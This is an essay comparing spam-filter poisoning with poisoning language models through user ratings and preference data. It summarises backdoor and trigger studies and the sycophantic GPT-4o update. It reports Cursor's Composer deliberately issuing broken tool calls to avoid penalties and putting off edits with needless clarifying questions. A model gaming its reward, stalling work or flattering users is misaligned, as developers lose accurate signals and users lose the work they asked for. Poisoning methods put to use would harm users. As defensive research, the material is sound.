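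In a small trial, this defence caught every dictionary attack email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Every attack email reduced the number of legitimate test messages that the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a threshold between the two figures separated the two groups. Mason thought the defence might be worth adding to SpamBayes.

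The defence failed against the focused attack. An email designed to block a competitor's bid does little damage to other messages, and the bid itself can't be in the test set because it hasn't arrived yet. In larger trials, the defence removed only a quarter of the attack emails even when the attacker knew every word of the target message. About four in five target messages still failed to reach the inbox. The defence also rejected about 3% of harmless mail and made training roughly a hundred times slower.

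That much computation was manageable for SpamBayes, which learns from an email by adding to its word counts. To measure the exact effect of each rating on a language model, a developer would have to train the model with and without that rating. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of just 50 training examples on GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million weights. Training involves some randomness, so the researchers repeated the comparison 50 times, each time training one model on everything and 50 models that each left out one example. Kimi K2.5, the model beneath Composer 2, has more than 8,000 times as many weights as GPT-2 small. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) points out that each example has a smaller effect in a larger dataset, which makes the effect harder to measure.

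Researchers instead estimate the effect without retraining, using a method from statistics called influence functions. They start with the model's loss, a number that is higher when the model does worse. For each weight, they calculate how the loss on a trusted test set would change if the weight increased slightly, and do the same for the loss on the training example. The estimate is

influence = −(slopes of the test loss) · H⁻¹ · (slopes of the example's loss).

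H is a table of how the slopes change as the weights move. A positive result means giving the example more weight would make the model do worse on the test set.

In a hypothetical model with only two weights, raising the first by one small unit adds 1 to the test loss, and raising the second by one unit adds 2. With H left out, if training on a rating raises the first weight by two units and the second by one, it adds 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 to the test loss, so the rating looks harmful.

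H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a real language model it is far too large to use. Approximations either leave H out or estimate it from simpler quantities. Storing the slopes is also difficult, because each example has one for every weight being trained.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied such an approximation to human ratings. They took 15,000 human comparisons between pairs of replies and changed about 6.6% of the labels to favour the longer reply. They then trained a reward model on these labels and estimated how each one affected the model's performance on a trusted set of concise, helpful replies. Given one altered and one unaltered label, the method ranked the altered one as more harmful about 80% of the time, or 71% when the labels had been changed to favour flattery. In the original data,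 human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels that the method ranked as most suspicious to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

Min and colleagues needed as few as 50 trusted examples, but these had to resemble the training data. With a trusted set from a different source, performance fell to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. They also chose the trusted set knowing which bias they were looking for, which a developer facing an unknown attacker could not do. Compressing the slopes for 100,000 ratings took 11.1 hours, and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds. More computers would shorten this, but without them the check takes more than twice as long as Cursor's whole cycle.

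In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether these methods identify the right data. They removed every sentence with a certain property from a training set, trained a second model on the rest, and confirmed that it no longer learned the corresponding skill. They then checked whether three approximations could identify the removed sentences as the source of the first model's skill. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples had the right property. For sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, and for facts about the world it was 35%. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related and probably helped the model learn. A developer who deleted everything with a high score would therefore lose much harmless data.

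The methods also estimate the effect of one example at a time, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that this can miss the effect of a group. This is a serious drawback against poisoned ratings, because a single false rating may do almost nothing to a language model until thousands of others push the model in the same direction. In SpamBayes, by contrast, one dictionary email did visible damage by itself.

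### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of these checks on a language model involved no attacker. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. As well as flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

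OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse.

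The update went through most of the checks that the operators' view relies on. OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched because of the users' response. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said users were also more likely to return daily to this version. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that managers approved the release despite the team's warning because they prioritised engagement.

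OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

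A limit on each user's share would not have helped, since the misleading feedback came from many honest people. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal that OpenAI had added to the training, and a model trained to win approval will tend to do well on such a test. A golden set with cases of sycophancy or a rule that gave the testers a veto might have caught the problem. The episode therefore supports checking a model before release, but shows that the checks need a different source of evidence from the training.

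OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes would help against a similar accidental fault. It is less clear that they would help against deliberate poisoning, because nobody had designed the April update to get past the tests.

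### How Composer exploited its rewards

Composer, too, learned unwanted behaviour without an attacker. To read a file or run a command, the model has to issue a tool call in the correct format. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to issue broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. Suppose success earned +1, failure earned −1 and the model had a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt would earn −0.4 on average, while a broken call would earn 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. It also used written hints to train Composer 2.5. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* explains that one wrong call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward, whereas a hint listing the available tools could correct that one step.

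The other trick was harder to separate from good behaviour. Composer's reward depended partly on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave the model no reason to stop asking them. The share of replies containing edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

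Jackson and colleagues argued that live training makes such tricks more likely but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will object, which alerts developers to the trick. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) supports part of this argument. It reports that language models can discover previously unknown misbehaviour by analysing how users respond.

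This is a reasonable defence against behaviour that annoys people, but not against behaviour they like, such as the flattery in GPT-4o, or faults they cannot see, such as security holes. Cursor noticed even the needless questions because it was tracking how often the model edited code, and it does not mention user complaints in its account.

### Faults that passed the checks in 2026

Two cases from 2026 suggest that testing before release still misses ordinary faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why the company's coding agent got worse for some users in March and April. The causes were three changes to the software around the model, not poisoning or retraining. One was an instruction to keep replies short. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline, but broader tests, run after users complained, showed a 3% drop. Another was a bug that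 repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. It got past human and automated code review and several kinds of testing, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. The company said users' reports allowed it to identify and fix the problems. It promised broader tests, a waiting period and gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable.

The other case did involve training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. The habit came to attention through people rather than a drop in test scores. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the mentions of creatures asked colleagues to include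 them in the investigation.

The increase in mentions of goblins did not look alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after the habit became more obvious in GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but two thirds of the mentions of goblins. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for that personality favoured replies with creature words, and the habit had also spread to replies without the personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees noticed goblins in that model too, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress them.

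## The case that user feedback exposes language models in a new way

ChatGPT learned to mention goblins from a reward meant for one personality. A spam filter couldn't pick up such a habit, because it only assigns labels. Poisoning SpamBayes puts messages in the wrong folder, whereas poisoning a language model may lead it to tell people false things. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) described ratings from ordinary users as a new way to attack language models. The paper covers only language models, so the comparison with filters extends its argument.

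Feedback on a filter moves the boundary between two labels, whereas a vote on a language model's reply makes a whole passage of text more or less probable, including any factual claim, opinion or line of code in it. Users can't edit the reply, but their request largely determines its content. Someone who gets the model to write a false statement and then clicks thumbs-up has in effect chosen both the training text and its rating. The model may later repeat the statement to other people, and the developer's tests will miss it unless they cover that subject.

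A spammer who mails pill advertisements to their own accounts and clicks "Not Spam" also chooses both the text and the label. But a language model's weights can store factual claims, so poisoned feedback could teach it the false claim that a turbine maker has gone bankrupt, whereas a spam filter's poisoned score for "turbine" only affects whether an email reaches the inbox.

Researchers have found that the terms for attacks on classifiers don't fit models that write. A "targeted" attack on a classifier aims for one particular wrong label, while an "untargeted" attack succeeds with any wrong label. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker may instead want a language model to use a certain word or include an insult in its replies.

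Hillel and colleagues' experiments tested three reasons why people have considered user ratings low-risk: honest ratings should outnumber malicious ones, preference tuning supposedly changes a model's tone more than its knowledge, and users can only rate what the model writes.

### How a vote can teach a false statement

Most of the tests used Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023 with about 7 billion weights. The imagined attacker can send requests and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, like any other user. No real users took part; a script assembled the attacker's rated conversations and mixed them with ordinary ones from a public dataset.

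The attacker writes a request that the model sometimes answers with a true statement and sometimes with a false one, then upvotes the false statement and downvotes the true one. The attack works best when the two are about equally likely. If the false statement appears with probability p, the attacker can upvote it in a fraction p of attempts, but each upvote has less effect if the statement is already likely. In a simplified model where a single score decides between the two statements, the slope of log(p) with respect to that score is 1 − p. The average effect of an attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%.

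This part of the attack often worked. Zephyr produced the false statement 68% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 43%. The researchers could not go on to train GPT-5, so its result shows only that an advanced model will write the text an attacker wants to upvote.

They updated Zephyr with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference tuning that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each reply. For a request x and a reply y, it uses

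r = log(new probability of y given x / old probability of y given x)

loss = 1 − σ(f · β · (r − z)).

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. The rating f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. At the start of training r is zero, and it grows as the reply becomes more likely. σ is the function that turns a spam filter's total into a probability. The setting β, here 0.1, controls how sharply the loss responds to r, and z measures how far the model's replies to x have drifted overall.

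Suppose training raises the probability of an upvoted reply from 50% to 80%. Then r is log(1.6), or 0.47, and if z is close to zero, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.488. If the user had downvoted the reply, the same change would have raised the loss to 0.512. The loss does not depend on whether the reply is true or why the model wrote it.

### What the attack achieved

In the first experiment, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned with claims about an invented animal. The researchers then asked Zephyr to choose between a statement that treated the animal as real and one that denied it existed. Zephyr chose the false statement 5% of the time before training and 51% of the time afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's requests had also included the researchers' test question. When the researchers wrote the poisoned examples themselves instead of getting the model to generate them, the figure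 was 97%.

A model that guessed at random would choose the false statement half the time, so the 51% result shows that Zephyr had lost its preference for the true answer, not that it believed the false one. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across many subjects, stayed at around 60%, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the change.

The second experiment planted false financial news, such as a sudden 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. Before the poisoning, Zephyr chose the false headlines 34% of the time, probably because small models often guess about such news. In the 2025 version of the study, 250 to 1,000 poisoned examples raised this to between 75% and 87%. With 1,000 poisoned examples, increasing the ordinary ones from 2,000 to 10,000 lowered the success rate only from 85% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggested that the poisoned examples all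 push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other things and don't cancel them out. The 2026 version reports the 73% result with one poisoned example for every 100 ordinary ones. That would mean 100 poisoned examples rather than 1,000, so it is unclear how many the result required.

The third experiment encouraged Zephyr to write code that switches off the check that a program is connected to the genuine server. After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, Zephyr preferred the insecure code in 53% of two-choice questions. When asked to write a program, it included the flaw 60% of the time.

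An attacker could supply 200 examples from 20 accounts if the developer accepted ten ratings per account. But those examples made up a tenth of the training data. A large service would collect far more ordinary ratings, so 200 examples would be a smaller share and might have less effect. For backdoors planted in a model's initial training, however, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

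The experiments also had no filter for suspicious feedback. A developer could discard hundreds of conversations in which a user dictates possible answers and then upvotes the same claim, because that pattern looks unusual. Hillel and colleagues acknowledged that commercial services may have safeguards they could not test. They also found that varying the wording of the attacker's requests made the attack slightly more effective in free text, so a filter that looked only for repeated wording would be a weak defence.

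### Choosing a false answer and writing one

People usually ask a chatbot open questions, such as what a certain animal is, rather than giving it two answers to choose from. On open questions, the false facts mostly disappeared. When Hillel and colleagues used training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples with 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to the kind of answer it had given before. It gave poisoned answers only when they used 10,000 examples and poisoned half of them, and then in 16% of cases. A conference poster by the same team reports success rates at large volumes of 11% for the invented animals and 8% for the false news.

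Different training settings may explain some of the gap. The researchers used a step size five times as large for the two-choice tests as for the open questions. For the open questions, they used the smaller step and made three passes through the data instead of one to keep the model from collapsing. The highest success rates therefore come from settings that the researchers avoided when the model had to write, and a chatbot developer would avoid them for the same reason.

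Preference tuning can teach facts, despite the weak results. When the researchers wrote the poisoned examples themselves, pairing plain questions with false answers, Zephyr repeated the false claims in 93% of its answers to open questions. An ordinary user has to make a contrived request to get the false answer, and Zephyr seems to have learned to give it mainly in reply to such requests.

The insecure code was an exception, perhaps because Zephyr could already write it. Hillel and colleagues suggested that it is easier to strengthen something a model sometimes does than to override its knowledge with a new concept. If so, ordinary users' votes pose a greater risk to a model's habits than to its factual knowledge. That still leaves coding assistants at risk, since their users may accept an insecure program because it works. Narrow training on insecure code can also cause harmful behaviour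 on other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

The 2026 version of the study added a test with direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that learns from pairs of replies to the same request. Its loss is

loss = −log σ(β · (r of the preferred reply − r of the rejected reply)).

With the same 10% of poisoned data, DPO produced an 11% effect in the two-choice test and 5% in open answers. It is unclear from the description whether 11% is the new rate or the increase, but either way the effects are far below the 51% and 65% for KTO. *LLM Hypnosis* states in its abstract that the effects persist under both methods, which is true only in that DPO did not remove them completely.

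The DPO formula suggests one reason a model can learn a preference without acting on it. The loss depends only on how the preferred reply's probability changes relative to the rejected reply's. Suppose the preferred reply falls from a probability of 1% to 0.5%, while the rejected one falls from 10% to 0.1%. The loss has gone down and the model now ranks the preferred reply higher, yet it gives that reply half as often as before.

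Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, observed a gap between how models rank replies and what they write. They poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO dataset so that the preferred reply included an unprompted negative view of AI. After training, Qwen2.5-7B ranked the attacker's reply higher in 99.6% of the poisoned pairs but expressed a negative view in only 7% of its answers to new requests about AI. For the smaller Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 98.7% and 30%. Before the attack, both models gave such answers 1% of the time. Some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of generalizing, since the rankings were measured on training pairs and the answers on new requests.

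### Attackers who can edit the preference data

Most earlier studies gave the attacker more power than a chatbot user has. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) let the attacker write complete preference pairs, including both replies. Adding pairs equal to 1% to 5% of the original dataset was enough to make a model mention a chosen person or product favourably or unfavourably. An attacker might get such pairs into a public preference dataset, which developers often use.

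In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 21 models with up to 14 billion weights. In one attack, they altered 3% of a public dataset by adding a short trigger sentence to the requests and rewriting the preferred replies to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They then trained each model with DPO and measured how much more often it mentioned the subject when the trigger was present. Averaged over the four subjects, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Most models behaved almost normally without the trigger.

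Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 31 points for the model with 7 billion weights and 78 for the one with 14 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model was slightly more resistant. The choice of trigger could matter more than the choice of model. The rate at which Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla rose by 6 points when the trigger was an ordinary sentence and by 97 points when it was an out-of-place word.

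Fu and colleagues also varied the amount of poison. For Tesla and Llama-3-8B, their results roughly fit

log(frequency of mentions) = 143.37 × (poisoned share) − 7.41,

so each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the frequency by about four. They concluded that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. Their formula suggests otherwise for very small amounts. Poisoning 0.1% of the data would raise the frequency from about 0.06% to 0.07%, which few people would notice.

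A second attack swapped the preferred and rejected replies in 5% of another dataset to make the model worse in one respect when the trigger appeared. Helpfulness fell by 21% to 58%, depending on the model, but truthfulness fell by only 2% to 20%. This is consistent with the evidence from Zephyr that feedback changes a model's habits more easily than its grasp of facts.

A variation used the date as the trigger, with poisoned requests dated 2024 or 2025 and clean ones dated 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for years up to 2023 and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, although neither year appeared in the training data. A developer who tested this model with requests dated 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and Kaspersky's poisoned spam filter had much the same fault.

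### Whether a reward model gives protection

KTO and DPO train the language model directly on ratings. Using the ratings to train a reward model first might average out a small number of false votes.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* with a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests when a certain phrase was present. They used four models with up to 8 billion weights. With the smallest, Qwen3 1.7B, reversing 2% of the preference pairs was enough to make the backdoor work every time under DPO. When they used the pairs to train a reward model instead, reversing even 5% had no meaningful effect.

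The protection failed when the attacker could also reach an earlier stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, or about 90. Clean preference training afterwards appeared to remove the backdoor, but training with a poisoned reward model brought it back. If a company uses highly rated conversations as examples to imitate and also trains a reward model on the ratings, the same group of users can influence both stages.

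Attackers may not need to vote if a reward model rates the replies. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) considered malicious users who supply only requests. One method was to pick requests that led to toxic replies the reward model still scored highly. When these requests made up 1% of the training data, the model's replies became up to twice as toxic whenever a word the attackers had chosen appeared.

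Developers may also fail to notice that a reward model has gone wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted the labels used to train reward models with between 86 million and 2 billion weights. Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the reward signal, which suggests that these models can tolerate a lot of bad data. But their accuracy on the standard test, which measures how often a reward model picks the reply that people preferred, barely changed. With half the labels corrupted, picking the replies with the highest rewards was no better than picking at random, even though the reward model's own scores kept rising. Wu measured damage to the signal as a whole, so far fewer false labels might distort it on a single subject.

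Asking people to confirm their ratings may not help much either. In another of Wu's experiments, participants failed to notice 91% of the times the experimenter secretly swapped their preferences.

### Honest users who cannot judge the result

Anyone who receives a pill advertisement can see that it is spam, but people who ask a language model for help often can't tell whether the answer is right, so even their honest feedback may teach it the wrong thing. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this problem in 127 simulations lasting from two weeks to a year. In each, a small model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights attempted 30 tasks a day for simulated users. Each night, a judge selected the attempts that seemed successful, and the model trained on them.

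Some of the judges were separate models that read the user's reaction. One version scored polite resignation as approval, and three of its five simulations collapsed after the first night's training. In a customer service test, the customers could not see whether the agent had completed their task. The judge classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 two-week simulations of a shopping task, models that learned from a higher share of failures generally ended up worse (rank correlation −0.81).

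Repeated updates might help an attacker too. If the first update raises the chance of a false reply from 1% to 5%, the attacker will have five times as many opportunities to upvote it before the next update. *LLM Hypnosis* did not test this, because it trained on a single batch of feedback for each result. It also did not test how long a false belief would survive further training on clean data.

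### Larger models and possible defences

No one appears to have published a test of the *LLM Hypnosis* attack on a model as large as those that companies now update from user feedback. Kimi K2.5, the basis of Cursor's Composer 2, has more than 70 times as many weights as the largest models in *PoisonBench*. A larger model may be better at recognising a false claim, or it may be better at learning one from a few examples. The mixed results within the Qwen and Yi families give little reason to expect size alone to solve the problem.

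Researchers have begun to design defences for preference data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that a preference between two replies affects the trained model less directly than a numerical reward does, which makes the result of an attack harder to predict. But in a simplified type of model, a developer can calculate how much harm a reversed preference could do. Yang, Xu and Lai based a defence on this calculation in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). They believed it was the first version of DPO built to resist deliberately reversed labels.

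Their method describes each reply by a list of numbers and scores each pair by β times the distance between its two lists. This score is the size of the change in the training step if somebody reverses the label, and it stays the same throughout training. The developer assumes that an attacker has reversed at most K labels and removes the K pairs with the highest scores, without trying to work out which labels are false. Among the N − K pairs that remain, reversed labels can shift the average training step by no more than

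K · δ/(N − K),

where δ is the highest remaining score. With 10,000 pairs and K = 100, that is about 1% of δ. A gentler version of the method gives the high-scoring pairs less weight and keeps them in the data.

The defence discards some of the most informative honest pairs, and the developer has to guess K. The mathematical guarantee applies only to the simplified models, although Yang and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on small, more realistic models. The defence might also miss the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, where the true and false statements can differ by only a few words. Such pairs could have low scores and stay in the training data, though each would then have less effect on the model.

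## The case for cutting off attackers' money and infrastructure

A developer who discards suspicious ratings leaves the attacker free to send more. Around 2010, researchers, many of them at the University of California, San Diego, proposed going after the attacker's business instead. They studied shops that used spam to sell pills, replica watches and pirated software, not language models. They argued that losing the means to take payment can end a spammer's income, while a filter only raises the spammer's costs.

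A simple formula shows why:

profit = N · d · b · m − costs.

Here N is the number of emails sent, d is the share that gets read, b is the share of readers who buy, and m is the spammer's commission on a sale. Suppose a spammer sends 100 million emails, 1% get read, one reader in 10,000 buys, and the commission is $40. The income is $4,000. A filter that halves d cuts this to $2,000, but the spammer can make up the loss by sending 200 million emails, which costs little on other people's hijacked computers. If the shop can't charge its customers, m is zero and the spammer earns nothing, however many emails go out.

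Spam filters also fail to stop some people who want to buy what the spam advertises. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a 2015 survey of research on internet crime by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of the revenue from pills advertised by email came from people who had opened their spam folder to click on the links.

### From the email to the pills

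*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) followed spam from the inbox to the delivery of the goods. In one example, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) sent an advertisement for Viagra on 27 October 2010. The link used a domain registered in Russia nine days earlier. A computer in China directed visitors to the shop's pages on a machine in Brazil, and the payment page came from Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan collected the money from the customer's card. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai in India.

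Affiliate programmes ran most of the operation for spammers. These businesses provided the shop, arranged payment and delivery, and typically paid spammers 30% to 50% of each sale they brought in. Many spammers therefore depended on the same programme and its bank.

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the weakest link by asking how many other suppliers could provide each service, and how much time and money switching would take. A chokepoint is a service that attackers need, that few suppliers offer and that is slow or expensive to replace. Losing one costs attackers the price of the replacement plus the income they lose in the meantime.

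The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010. They identified 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands selling pills, replicas or software, which together accounted for 38% of the links. They then attempted 120 purchases, using a different prepaid Visa card for each. The company that issued the cards could see which bank had requested each payment. It authorised 76 purchases, which went through only 13 banks. Three of the banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, measured by spam volume.

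Domain registration was also concentrated, with one Russian company handling almost 40% of the domains. But a spammer could replace a domain for less than $1, rent hosting from $30 a month, or buy access to a thousand hijacked computers in Asia for $5 to $10. A new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks to arrange, and the researchers found no provider that would open one in less than five days. They kept making purchases for another four months, and although many programmes changed banks, only one bank was new to them.

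The 95% figure depends on the assumption that all the shops in a programme used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases. It also covers only businesses that sold something, so it excludes criminals who steal passwords, who don't need a merchant account. The researchers also left out pornography and gambling.

Levchenko and colleagues also encountered poisoned data. More than 13 million of the nearly 18 million domains they collected came from a botnet called Rustock, whose operators were filling emails with junk domains to corrupt the blocklists that filters use. The junk domains could make a blocklist less useful, but they couldn't hide which bank took a customer's money.

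The researchers suggested that American banks refuse card payments to the few banks that served these shops, as they already did for some online gambling. Investigators could add a bank to the list of refused banks after a few test purchases, faster than a programme could find a new bank.

### What happened after complaints to Visa

The owners of the counterfeited brands soon led a similar effort. A brand owner would buy a product from a shop, identify the bank that took the payment and complain to the card network. The network could fine the bank or, as a last resort, bar it from serving merchants. Visa tightened its rules and raised its fines in June 2011.

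McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the results in *Priceless*. Over two years they completed 429 orders from 40 affiliate programmes, 25 selling pharmaceuticals and 15 selling software. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines, so a programme that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

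The researchers then checked whether the programmes found another way to take payments. They looked at what happened after 233 merchant descriptors, the names that appear on customers' card statements, went out of use. Brand owners had complained about 48 of them.

| Next successful purchase from the programme | No complaint (185 descriptors) | Complaint (48 descriptors) |
|---|---|---|
| Through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
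| Through another bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| None | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints usually drove a programme to another bank, but did not clearly put it out of business. Purchases stopped in 21% of cases after a complaint and 18% without one, a difference that could easily be chance. After a complaint, purchases stopped less often among the pharmacies (4 of 32 cases, compared with 26 of 141 without a complaint) but more often among the software sellers (6 of 16, compared with 8 of 44).

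Software sellers faced a much more thorough campaign. In November 2011 a company that Thomas and colleagues identify as Microsoft began complaining about all the programmes that sold counterfeit software, and about each new account they opened. One programme told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for another bank. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later another message reported that all the software programmes had closed.

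Microsoft was helped by chance, because Latvijas Krajbanka, one of the four banks that had handled most of these payments, got into difficulty in a banking crisis at about the same time. But the programmes also lost accounts at other banks, and McCoy and colleagues concluded that Microsoft succeeded because it was persistent. Closing occasional accounts raised the sellers' costs, but pursuing every new account convinced banks that these customers weren't worth having.

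### How the sellers adapted

The surviving programmes tried to keep investigators from buying anything. Fourteen pharmaceutical programmes telephoned customers to confirm their orders, and others demanded a photo ID or a prescription. These checks also put off real customers. One spammer complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through.

Only the owner of a brand could complain about counterfeits of it, so two software programmes kept their banks by no longer selling the complaining company's products. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent for the same reason. Others disguised their payments as sales of cosmetics or groceries. In 2010 about 90% of the pharmaceutical purchases carried the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a false one. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental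 agency.

Few sellers could do without card payments. Some offered Western Union, Bitcoin or bank transfers, but customers were less familiar with these and could often find a competitor that still took Visa. The software sellers who tried PayPal and Bitcoin had little success.

By 2016 specialist payment companies were helping counterfeit shops avoid detection. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) explains that these companies used ordinary anti-fraud software and shared blacklists to reject investigators' test purchases while accepting orders from real customers. Investigators now had to evade the sellers' own abuse filter.

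### Shutting down servers and botnets

Other campaigns targeted the machines that sent spam. On 11 November 2008, two network providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company, after a *Washington Post* investigation. Criminals had been using McColo's servers to control six major botnets. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam sources, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. Spam was back to its earlier volume by the second half of March 2009, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009).

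Other organisations reported falls of between 5% and 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from companies that counted spam only after blocklists had removed much of it. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) found something similar at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the shutdown, the provider rejected up to 900,000 emails a day because they were addressed to people who didn't exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000. Blocklists also caught a smaller share of the remaining spam. Much of what disappeared was therefore crude spam that simple checks had already been stopping, so users would have noticed less change than the headlines suggested.

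Later shutdowns had even shorter effects. CircleID reported that spam fell by 30% when the hosting company 3FN went offline in June 2009. Spam volume recovered in less than a month, and after another host, Real Host, was shut down, it recovered in two days, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). The report concluded that spammers who lost one botnet bought, rented or built another. The operators of Mega-D, a large botnet, had it working again within a month.

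Rustock seemed different. It controlled about a million computers, according to Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011), and mostly advertised online pharmacies. Microsoft and law enforcement agencies shut it down on 16 March 2011. eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011) reports that daily spam fell from about 52 billion emails to 33 billion within a week. The total for March was only about 2% lower, partly because another botnet, Bagle, sent more spam and partly because the first half of the month came before the shutdown.

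A year later spam still hadn't recovered. The security company Commtouch, which counted more spam than eWeek's source did, estimated about 150 billion spam emails a day just before the shutdown and 94 billion in early 2012. CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock* (2012) argues that the Rustock shutdown caused only part of this fall. Commtouch estimated that the botnet had sent 30 billion emails a day, little more than half of the fall, and the decline had already begun in May 2010. Over the same period the authorities shut down other botnets and prosecuted more spammers and sellers of counterfeit goods.

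### Whether these measures were decisive

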